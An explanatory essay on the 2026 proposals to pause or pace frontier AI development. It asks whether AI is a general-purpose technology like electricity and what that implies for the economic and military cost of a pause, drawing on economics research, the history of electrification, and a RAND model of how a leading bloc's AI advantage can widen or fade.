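# A Pause on Frontier AI as Restraint of a General-Purpose Technology, and What That Does to Its Cost

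## What would a pause on frontier AI restrain?

A pause on frontier AI is an agreed halt to making the most capable general AI models more capable, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Proposals for one multiplied in 2026, as AI companies used their existing models for more of the work of building new ones and some of those companies' leaders began to warn that safety work was falling behind. Much of the discussion borrows from arms control, the treaties and inspections by which states limit weapons they might otherwise race to build. This makes sense because the two countries that matter most here, the United States and China, are military rivals. Unlike a warhead, which has a single use, a frontier model can help a military staff plan an operation, a chemist design a drug and a small firm write its accounting software. A stronger successor would probably be better at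 all of these, and people would go without those improvements while a pause kept it from being built.

AI companies describe civilian and security uses of AI together. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman list scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for disease and national security in one sentence about what AI already does. Governments have also had to deal with these uses together. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The same article mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security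 Agency for offensive cyber operations. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service entirely for several weeks. Although the controls were meant to protect security, they also cut off people who used the models for other purposes.

### What stops, and what it costs to stop

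Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. No model stays at the frontier for long. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 was at the frontier and could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

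The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a good example of a pause in the strict sense. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training (the computation that produces a new model) and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using current applications considered safe.

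Pacing is milder than a pause because it slows frontier development without stopping it. For example, a company that could release a much stronger model every three months might choose to release one every nine months. Pacing and a pause can delay the frontier equally. Four years at half speed produce the same progress as a two-year pause followed by two years at full speed, though with pacing some of the improvement comes sooner.

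Either choice has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. A farmer who leaves a field fallow for a year pays nobody but still loses the wheat it would have grown. A pause gives up whatever the unbuilt models would have done in the meantime beyond what existing models can do. If the pause ends, much of this benefit is delayed rather than permanently lost. For example, if a stronger model would have led chemists to a drug in 2028 and a pause moves the discovery to 2031, the world goes three years without the drug. Patients who die in those years never benefit from it.

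Existing models would continue to bring about change during a pause, so fewer benefits would be lost. In its essay, Anthropic considers a world in which capabilities freeze at the level of mid-2026, and expects major changes even so. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, so many that patching them became the bottleneck. Anthropic also expects that as today's models spread, firms of 100 people will increasingly do the work of 1,000. This scenario is a natural stall, which the company thinks unlikely, but the same reasoning applies to an agreed pause if current models stay in use. How much they would reduce the loss depends on how far the next generation would have surpassed them.

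### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

People often describe AI as dual-use, meaning it has both military and civilian uses. A guidance chip is also dual-use, since it can steer a missile or keep a survey drone on course. But the chip has few uses, so a government that wants to restrict it can identify the industries that will suffer, ask each what a substitute would cost, and add up the costs.

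Electricity, by contrast, is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. It lit streets and drove factory machines, and later inventors built refrigerators, radios and computers that ran on it. An official in 1900 estimating the cost of freezing power-generation technology could have counted the lamps and motors, but had no way to include computers, which had not yet been invented.

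Electricity is also dual-use, since it runs arms factories and radar. Nearly every general-purpose technology has some military use, but most dual-use technologies are far from general-purpose. We can therefore infer little about the cost of a restriction from the dual-use label, which fits the chip and the power grid equally well. The cost depends on how wide the range of civilian uses is and how much of that range has yet to be invented.

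### A limit on warheads, or on electrification

In the military framing, a pause resembles a limit on warheads. Each rival fears what the other will build but would settle for less if it could be sure the other would too, and inspectors provide that assurance. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls *AI 2040: Plan A*, one of the best-known proposals of 2026, "an arms control deal", and the Council on Foreign Relations article describes Anthropic's proposal as an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". Some of the people who build the models also use nuclear comparisons. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI likening the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", and reports that his colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project.

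Seen this way, the cost looks small. A state wants extra warheads mainly because its rival may have them, and if both forgo them, they can spend the money on something else.

Most of these comparisons, though, concern danger, trust and inspection. Anthropic mentions missile silos to say that training runs are easier to hide, and it cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement by which Washington and Moscow scrapped a class of missiles, as evidence that rivals can build inspection regimes. In the sentence about silos, the company adds that the inputs to training "are general-purpose", which is a point about detection, since chips and power supplies look much alike whatever their owner does with them. But the outputs of training are also general-purpose, in the everyday sense, and missiles are not. One can therefore accept the arms-control analogy on verification without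 accepting what it tends to imply about cost, that a pause would cost little.

If AI is a general-purpose technology, a pause would stop developers from building more capable models but leave existing ones in use. It would resemble a limit on electrification that banned better generators but let electricians go on wiring houses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI captures the power of cognition and can therefore do great good and great ill, much as the human mind can. Its abilities have also risen together. Four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and now they write most of the code the big AI companies use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei sees similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Unless someone finds a way to hold back only the abilities people fear, a pause would also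 limit the ones they want.

Investors have bet on the wide version. Axios classed roughly 40% of the stock market in July 2026 as part of the "AI narrative". Share prices reflect expectations, which may be wrong, and they don't measure what patients or workers would lose. Still, a pause would put a far larger share of people's savings at risk than any limit on warheads.

The comparison with electricity is also slanted. OpenAI favours it, and its statement on spreading the gains from AI widely, *Built for broad benefit*, opens with power lines reaching rural America in the 1920s, according to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI publishes plan to benefit everyone*, which remarks drily that this invites readers to see OpenAI as the power company. People who support a pause worry that AI might slip out of its operators' control, which nobody feared of a better generator. The military comparison includes that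 danger, although it misses much about cost.

### The proposals of 2026

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* recounts that researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but hardly any company leaders did besides Elon Musk. Three years later the companies made their own proposals, which vary widely in strength, and several wouldn't stop anything immediately. All of them apply to the development of more capable models, regardless of who would use them.

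Anthropic went first, on 4 June 2026. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. It warns of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Quartz reported that Clark, speaking on CNN, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In such a pause, several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would stop frontier work under the same conditions, and each would be able to check on the others. Anthropic said it expected to join. It ruled out little else, and the essay does not list permitted activities or specify what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would judge.

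*AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July. It is a year-by-year scenario of how the United States and China might delay superintelligence to 2040, written by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its announcement, *AI 2040*. The scenario contains two halts. In the first, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the whole world temporarily stops all new training runs while the two governments negotiate. Training then resumes in data centres that both can inspect, under a ceiling on capability that they raise together. The second halt begins in the mid-2030s, when models reach the level of the most gifted humans, and lasts about ten years according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Businesses keep using AI throughout, and during the second halt existing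 models work on medicine and the economy as well as on safety. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Even when slowed, the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Anyone who doubts that forecast will think the same plan requires a much larger sacrifice.

On 28 July staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan notes that they did not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told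 her that "they don't want a pause". They also presented caution as compatible with AI's benefits. In the passage that Reece (2026) quotes, society may need "the option to buy time" in order "to realize AI's potential".

Calls to slow down began in earnest in September. On the 4th, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in a letter on the site of the New York State Assembly (2026). On the 12th, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of some of the other large AI companies had joined the call within two days. Under Amodei's proposal, development would continue more slowly, and Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast".

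It was not yet clear what the leaders had endorsed. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that the industry had no agreed standard for "paced" development. The term might mean capability thresholds, a limit on how computing power is allocated, or a different split of resources between running current models and developing new ones. The choice matters for civilian users because a company that moved chips from training to serving customers would slow frontier development but could offer more of today's AI.

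OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is the most recent. Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. A laboratory that reached a threshold would have to stop there until it showed that its safeguards were sufficient. Development below the threshold would continue, and they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that they do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh on a company that, by its own account,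 had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", but it is hard to show that Downes is wrong until someone puts a number on the first limit.

OpenAI suggested measuring perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is a measure of general ability, so a laboratory that held its models at a given score would hold back their abilities in drug design and accounting as well as in military planning.

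## Is frontier AI a general-purpose technology?

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology in 1995. Their three criteria are wide use, continuing improvement and complementary invention, meaning new products and ways of working that would be worth little without the technology. The technology's own value depends heavily on what its users invent. Wide use alone isn't enough, since almost every industry uses screws, but a better screw seldom leads to a new kind of business.

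### The loop between the core and its uses

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, one sector makes the core technology, many others apply it, and each side's inventions raise the return on the other's. Suppose a manufacturer in the early twentieth century could develop an electric washing machine for $1 million. If power is expensive and reaches one home in ten, the machine might earn only $600,000, so the manufacturer doesn't develop it. If better generators make power cheap enough to reach half of all homes, the machine might earn $3 million, so the manufacturer develops it. Families who buy the machine use more electricity, and their bills help pay for the next generator. That generator makes power cheaper again, and another manufacturer can then profit from developing a refrigerator.

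Most inventions raise an economy's output once. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) explains that a general-purpose technology can raise it several times, because each round of innovation prepares the next. But no firm collects the whole benefit. A washing-machine maker, for example, doesn't consider what refrigerator makers will gain from cheaper power. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the firms that develop the technology and the firms that apply it therefore both invest less than would be best for everyone.

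The loop can also take decades. Electricity's early uses were mostly street lighting and street railways. In factories, a steam engine typically turned an overhead shaft, which drove each machine by a belt. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the shaft, and gained little. The larger gain came when each machine had its own motor, because the owner could then arrange machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building and new work habits. American manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

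### Job adverts and task lists

Economists have usually identified general-purpose technologies in hindsight, often from decades of patents. Goldfarb and colleagues looked for earlier signs in job postings, since a firm that plans to use a technology has to hire people who understand it. They searched about 202 million US postings from 2010 to October 2019 for those that listed skills in any of 21 much-discussed technologies, from 3D printing to quantum computing.

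To measure breadth of use, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a statistic best known from studies of income inequality. A coefficient of 0 would mean that every industry had an equal share of a technology's job postings, and 1 that a single industry had them all. They treated the number and proportion of research jobs as a sign that the technology was still improving. They used a separate Gini coefficient for research jobs alone as a proxy for complementary invention, because it showed whether many industries were doing research with the technology or only a few.

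In job adverts from 2019, machine learning, the family of methods behind today's AI models, ranked fifth for breadth, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and service-oriented architecture (an approach to software design). But it had the most research postings of the technologies compared, and those postings were the most widely spread across industries. Advocates of blockchain, nanotechnology and 3D printing had also called them general-purpose, but the adverts gave little support for those claims.

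Goldfarb and colleagues could only rank the technologies against one another, because there is no threshold score above which a technology counts as general-purpose. They also concede that a researcher who uses machine learning may do nothing to improve it, just as most people who use microscopes don't design them. Still, the 2010 data alone would have been evidence against machine learning being general-purpose, because too few industries were then hiring for the skill.

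*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,265 work tasks from a database of US occupations. The "GPTs" in its title are both the large language models behind ChatGPT and general-purpose technologies. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality. By the human ratings, a model alone could do this for 15% of tasks. With extra software built around the model, the share rose to 47%, or 56% by GPT-4's ratings. About 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks could be sped up this way. Interpreters and translators were among those with the largest share of such tasks, while dishwashers and floor sanders were among those with the smallest.

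The jump from 15% to 47% is evidence of complementary invention, or at least of room for it. On those figures, about two-thirds of the potential depended on software that developers had yet to build around the models. But the figures are estimates of potential, made by people who knew language models well and mostly hadn't done the jobs they were judging. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in the answer.

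In 2023, jobs that relied on science and critical thinking seemed less open to language models than other jobs. That finding now looks outdated, because by 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and Amodei saw similar gains in the sciences. Research is especially important in the theory of general-purpose technologies because many complementary inventions begin there. A tool that helps researchers could therefore speed up invention in any industry that has a laboratory.

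### Wide use, light use

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), similarly reports that adoption is rising fast among consumers and firms, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The pattern was the same among individual workers somewhat earlier, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

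A wide range of firms already use AI, though most of them do not use it extensively. It is easier to show that AI keeps improving. In two years it went from completing four-minute software tasks to completing twelve-hour ones, and few technologies have improved so quickly.

The evidence for complementary invention is thinner. Carollo and colleagues think that AI has all three characteristics, and cite related products such as coding assistants and search tools. These are real inventions, but they are close to the core technology, as lamps are to electric power. The counterpart of the rearranged factory would be something like a hospital or an insurer that had reorganized its work around AI. Few firms can have done this if their executives use AI for ninety minutes a week.

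### AI as normal technology

The best-known sceptical account of AI's economic effects is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2025, two weeks after the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity in their second sentence, although the title suggests that they doubt AI's importance. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that "we should treat AI like we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies." They accept that AI is a general-purpose technology and argue about how fast its effects will arrive.

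On their account, a new capability passes through several stages before it changes much. Developers have to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can move only so fast, and a more capable model does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They also cite medicine, where an American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

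They also doubt that faster work always produces more of what society wants. In law and scientific research, they argue, competition can cancel out the gain. For example, if every laboratory writes grant applications twice as fast, funders may receive twice as many applications but fund the same amount of science.

The 2026 surveys fit this account of adoption well. But the models improved enormously while most firms were barely using them, because investors expected demand later and paid for the improvement. This counts against a stronger claim sometimes read into the original essay. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes Narayanan and Kapoor to mean that each advance in AI must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, which would be a strict version of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop, in which the core technology can't improve until its users catch up. Still, the models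 may not be able to keep improving ahead of adoption indefinitely if the expected customers don't appear.

### What the productivity figures can settle

AI hardly shows in the productivity statistics yet, although one might expect a widely useful technology to. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, judge that AI has had a small effect on productivity across the American economy, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, less than half a percent a year.

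There are some signs of change. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies were mentioning AI more often when they discussed productivity with investors, though executives have reasons to want to appear up to date. The bank published firmer evidence in October. Its *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) found that productivity in the sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Eloundou and colleagues had rated information-processing industries among the most exposed to language models, so the gain has appeared roughly where one would expect it first, but the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it.

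A weak trace is also what the theory predicts at this stage. Wladawsky-Berger (2019) quotes the explanation that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave in a working paper called *The Productivity J-Curve*. A general-purpose technology pays off only after "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" and a rethinking of how firms organise production. (Rock is also one of the authors of *GPTs are GPTs*, so these are not wholly independent voices.)

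Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a week. The firm takes ten of them off production to retrain their colleagues and redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 90 while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The new way of working is a valuable asset, but statisticians don't count it as output. If the same 100 workers later produce 120 units, productivity appears to jump. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, which gives the paper its name.

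This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, low productivity growth in the early years can't count against the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology. A technology with little potential would also show low growth in its first few years. The theory gives no date by which the gains must appear, so its supporters can always ask for more time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar weakness in their own thesis, which they say is "almost tautological" in the eyes of many readers.

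Strong growth wouldn't settle whether frontier AI is a general-purpose technology either. The economist Paul Krugman points out that the productivity boom after the Second World War didn't come from radical new technologies. The boom that information technology brought in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early. The size of a technology's effect is therefore a separate question from its type. Economists can also disagree widely about the size. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that used the same formula and reached very different forecasts.

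The three criteria are easier to test than whether a technology will eventually raise growth. A technology fails them if it stays in a few industries, stops improving, or doesn't enable its users to build new things. AI has met the criterion for improvement and is meeting the one for breadth, while the evidence of complementary inventions is promising but early. This is enough to treat AI as a general-purpose technology when estimating the cost of a restriction, but not to determine how large that cost would be.

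### If AI can do the inventing

Some writers think the comparison with electricity understates the effects of AI. People had to invent the refrigerator and every other use of electricity. An AI system able to replace human researchers could improve its own core technology and also work out how to apply it, so neither half of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop would depend on human ideas. On this view, such a system would be a new kind of technology, and the history of steam and electricity would be a poor guide to its effects.

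Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, argues that AI can't be treated as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects. Clark helps run a company that is trying to build such systems, but the argument has other supporters. The Economist's *The AI boom* acknowledges that a technology able to do almost any task a typical person can do would take humanity into "uncharted economic territory". *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast doesn't fit the word "normal". On its reading, they expect AI to become able, over a few decades, to substitute for people in much of what people do, and the post argues that this wouldn't be normal however gradually it happened. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how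 slowly the labour market will change, but that AI might still transform what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. A drug still has to go through trials and get a regulator's approval, however quickly AI identifies the molecule. They don't expect self-improving AI to remove such limits by redesigning itself. But in a footnote they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

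How fast the benefits of AI arrive depends largely on which obstacles AI can't remove itself. AI can't make a five-year clinical trial finish in a week, but it might design the software, training and new procedures that a hospital needs. In the history of electricity, that sort of work took up many of the forty years. If AI takes over this work as well, past technologies will be a poor guide to how fast the benefits arrive. They will also be a poor guide to the dangers, because AI, unlike the dynamo, could help design its successor.

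### The technology and its next model

Even if AI is a general-purpose technology like earlier ones, halting frontier development would not necessarily give up most of its value, because the criteria apply to AI as a whole. That includes the models that would stay in use during a pause and everything people have yet to build with them.

Refrigerators and aluminium smelting both show that electricity was a general-purpose technology, but only smelting had to wait for better generators. Smelters needed far cheaper power than the earliest stations could supply. A family that wanted a refrigerator in 1930 needed wiring in the kitchen, but the power stations of the day were good enough.

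Some of AI's unrealised value could come from wider use of existing models, without new capabilities. In 2023, when models were much weaker, Eloundou and colleagues expected the economic effects of language models to keep growing "even if we halt the development of new capabilities today". Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically, which removed the obstacle of having to select one from a menu.

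Other uses are like the smelter. No software built around Claude Opus 3 would have let it do the day-long tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could. Researchers have not yet measured how much of AI's remaining value lies in each kind of use. Goldfarb and colleagues ranked machine learning as a whole, while Eloundou and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the software around it. Their evidence supports calling AI a general-purpose technology, but it does not show how much of AI's value depends on the next frontier model.

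## What do general-purpose technologies do to military power?

The military effect of a pause also depends mainly on how much of AI's value comes from the next frontier model. If armed forces gain mostly by finding uses for the models they already have, they would lose little in the first years of a pause. But if a country could turn a lead of a few months into lasting dominance, a government's decision on a pause would also determine its place in the balance of power.

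### Searchlights and death rays

Scholars of military innovation have mostly studied single inventions, such as the aircraft carrier and the nuclear bomb, which are easy to compare because a navy either has carriers or doesn't. Electricity, by contrast, had no single military use and no clear date on which an army acquired it. Ding and Dafoe (2023) found in *Engines of power* that very little research had examined electricity's effect on warfare.

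A general-purpose technology changes many military activities, usually over decades, whereas a submarine changes one kind of fighting. A general-purpose technology also makes the civilian factories that supply the armed forces more productive. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, call what electricity did to armed forces a "general-purpose military transformation".

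Armed forces used electricity in searchlights that guarded harbours against night attacks, circuits that fired ships' guns, and telephones and wireless telegraphs that carried orders. The dreadnought, the most admired battleship of its time, relied on electrical range finders and communications to direct its heavy guns at long range. In the First World War, British wireless intelligence tracked German submarines. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s had instead predicted weapons such as engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield and rays that would destroy armies, and the inventor of the Gatling gun had claimed that a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace.

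Electricity also changed what factories could make. During the First World War, the US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres so that arms factories would have enough. During the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electrification was only one reason, but mass production on that scale relied on factories where each machine had its own motor. The political scientist Michael Beckley, whom Ding and Dafoe cite, studied hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

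All this took a long time. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried wireless sets by 1900, but Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

### Britain, Russia and the submarine

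Ding and Dafoe argue that countries with a strong civilian industry in a general-purpose technology gain the most military power from it, because most of the skills are in that industry. The US Army struggled to keep its electricians in the years before 1914, when private firms paid about $100 a month for skills that earned a sergeant about $40. The army had also built its coastal defences to run on direct current. Civilian industry moved to alternating current, and the army eventually followed because a separate system cost too much to maintain.

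Their main test compares Britain, which had a strong electrical industry, with Russia, which had a weak one. Russian officers were keen on electricity. The military sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised firms, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. In 1904, Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, which nobody had done in combat before. But these successes remained isolated. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders, and they took 100,000 Russian soldiers prisoner.

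Russia was also much poorer than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe tested whether poverty could explain the whole difference by looking at submarines, which arrived in the same years but had hardly any civilian uses. Russia did far better with submarines. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic, compared with 15 for British submarines. If poverty or conservative officers had kept Russia from electrifying its army, they should have held back its submarines too.

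The theory would have been weakened if a single electrical weapon had decided wars, if armed forces had adopted electricity as quickly as submarines, or if Russia had electrified its forces without an electrical industry. The first and third clearly didn't happen, but the evidence on speed is mixed. Leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913, 13 years after the first modern submarine. Electric firing of guns took far longer. The Royal Navy introduced it in the early 1870s, and by 1914 only half of its battle fleet had director firing, in which one central position controls a ship's guns. Radio, however, spread about as quickly as submarines. The Royal Navy had a working, if patchy, global network by 1914, 14 years after it fitted its first sets. Submarines are also an imperfect comparison because they relied on electrical technology themselves, and one of the main faults of Russia's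 boats was their dependence on Germany for diesel-electric engines.

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of relying on a single case, electricity, but still apply its lessons to AI. They expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in autonomous weapons. The current wave of AI began with breakthroughs in the early 2010s, so if it follows electricity's timetable, large military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. In a footnote, they mention evidence that such delays have shortened with each new technology. They submitted their revised article on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

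### Who gains from a technology anyone can buy

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, had already drawn a comparison like the one with electricity, calling AI an enabler, closer to the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. He pointed out that the same kind of algorithm that tags holiday photos could pick out objects in drone video, which the Pentagon's Project Maven was then trying to do. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, but his comparison suits today's general models even better.

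Horowitz thought AI might narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. If the military uses of AI stay close to the commercial ones, companies will spread the technology around the world and no country will keep a lead for long. But some uses, such as coordinating a battle at machine speed, may have no commercial counterpart. If these matter most, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing power, the first country to develop them could stay ahead, though it would still have to use them well. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy wanted its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, while Japan and the United States turned the carrier into a floating airfield.

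Ding and Dafoe doubt that AI will narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries, because buying a technology such as electricity or AI does not by itself enable an army to use it widely. A small country's defence ministry might subscribe to the same chatbot as the Pentagon but have nobody who could connect it to the supply depots. If the strongest militaries can also draw on the strongest AI industries, the technology will reinforce their advantage.

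### Inventing first or adopting widely

Ding later extended the argument from armies to whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. On the *Research* page of his website, he says that most theories focus on the "Eureka" moment of invention, whereas he asks why some states were better at adopting new technologies at scale. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, for example, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through more of its industries and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread further through American business. Ding attributes such differences largely to education systems that produced many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

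By this standard, Ding considers China weaker than its research output suggests. In a working paper, he also finds that its civilian and defence industries share technology, facilities and staff much less efficiently than their American counterparts, although many people in Washington believe the opposite.

The reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mostly accept that adoption matters. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory explains the past but helps little with the present, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He also complains that the book is "devoid of politics", since new technologies create losers who may resist them. David Kang thinks Japan never had enough people to overtake the United States. China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy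 with a quarter of America's income per person.

In his reply, Ding says that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a state with a large population must spend more on welfare and internal security. By his figures, Japan's economy peaked at 71% of America's, while China's is now around 65%. He points to patent studies that try to identify general-purpose technologies early, and agrees that the politics of adoption deserves more research.

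The reviewers Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers. This question matters more for a pause, and Ding's reply doesn't address it. Ding's theory depends on skilled people being scarce. Russia was short of electricians, and importing more dynamos would not have supplied them. But a model that could do an engineer's work would supply the skill along with the technology. The country with the best model might then also have the most engineering skill, and leading at the frontier would be a way to lead in adoption.

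### A lead that feeds itself

Those who think a short lead could be decisive point out that AI can help build better AI. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival, and its models then triple the speed of its research. By the time the rival reaches the company's old position, the company has made progress that would previously have taken it 18 months. Copying doesn't help the rival much, because whatever it copies is already out of date. With a large enough gap, the leading country could design weapons, break into computer networks and run factories far better than anyone else. On this view, if AI spread as slowly as electricity did, the country behind would have too little time to adapt.

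Horowitz doubted that any country could get so far ahead before others caught up. But when he wrote, only half of AI researchers expected AI to be able to write a bestseller by 2049, according to a survey he cites.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical model to examine when an early lead would last. The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following one in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in hardware and other capital. These gaps tend to widen because better AI is easier to deploy, deployment provides lessons that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the spread of knowledge tend to narrow them.

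Let T be the gap in technology and D the gap in deployment. Once the initial head start is over, and as long as the leader has enough hardware, the model comes down to two equations:

yearly change in T = aT + bD

yearly change in D = cT + dD

The number a describes how the technology gap changes by itself, and d describes how the deployment gap does. The number b is the strength of the lessons from deployment, and c is the boost that better technology gives to deployment. The gaps close only if a + d is negative and ad is greater than bc.

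For example, suppose both gaps stand at 10 and each would shrink by a fifth per year on its own, so a and d are both −0.2. If b and c are 0.1, each gap loses 2 points in the first year and gains 1 from the other, and the lead fades. If b and c are 0.3, each loses 2 and gains 3, so the lead grows even though each gap would shrink on its own. A positive a would mean that better AI directly speeds up AI research, which people often call an intelligence explosion. In these equations, any positive a keeps the lead growing.

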